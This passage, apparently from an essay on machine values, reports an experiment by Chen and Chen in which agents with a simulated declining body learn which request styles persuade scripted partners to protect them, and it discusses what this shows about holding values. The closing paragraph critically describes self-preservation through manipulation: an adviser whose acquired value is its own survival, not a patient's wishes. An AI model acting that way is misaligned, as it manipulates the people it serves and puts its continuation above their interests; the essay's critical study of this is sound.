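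Chen and Chen then tested whether lasting damage mattered. They copied agents that had been through 60 encounters and restored some copies' health after every round. These copies still used the right expression for each kind of request about as reliably, and their words still influenced their partners. So what the agents had learned about language did not depend on their bodies continuing to decline. The experiment doesn't show whether an agent could learn equally well without a declining body from the start, but the rule for learning about partners doesn't use health.

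When damage lasted, a well-chosen answer left the agent healthier in the next round. Over at most 40 further rounds, agents that used what they had learned about particular partners and styles of request survived about one round longer than agents that ignored those differences. When health was restored each time, a good answer no longer affected the agent's future.

This experiment concerns holding a value more than knowing or weighting one. The agent's choices depend on its own remaining life, and its past changes how it acts, which meets part of what Zare requires for character. But Chen and Chen wrote the goal of preserving life into the agent, so they did not show that a vulnerable body produces such a goal. They acknowledge other limits too. They tested one set-up with no human participants, using scripted partners, four possible actions and a software body that consists of a single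 falling number.

The agent also never had to work out what somebody else wanted from life. It learned which words would persuade others to protect it, which is a worrying skill in an adviser. If the 84-year-old woman asked such a system about her operation, the value it had acquired would be its own survival, not her wish to stay at home.
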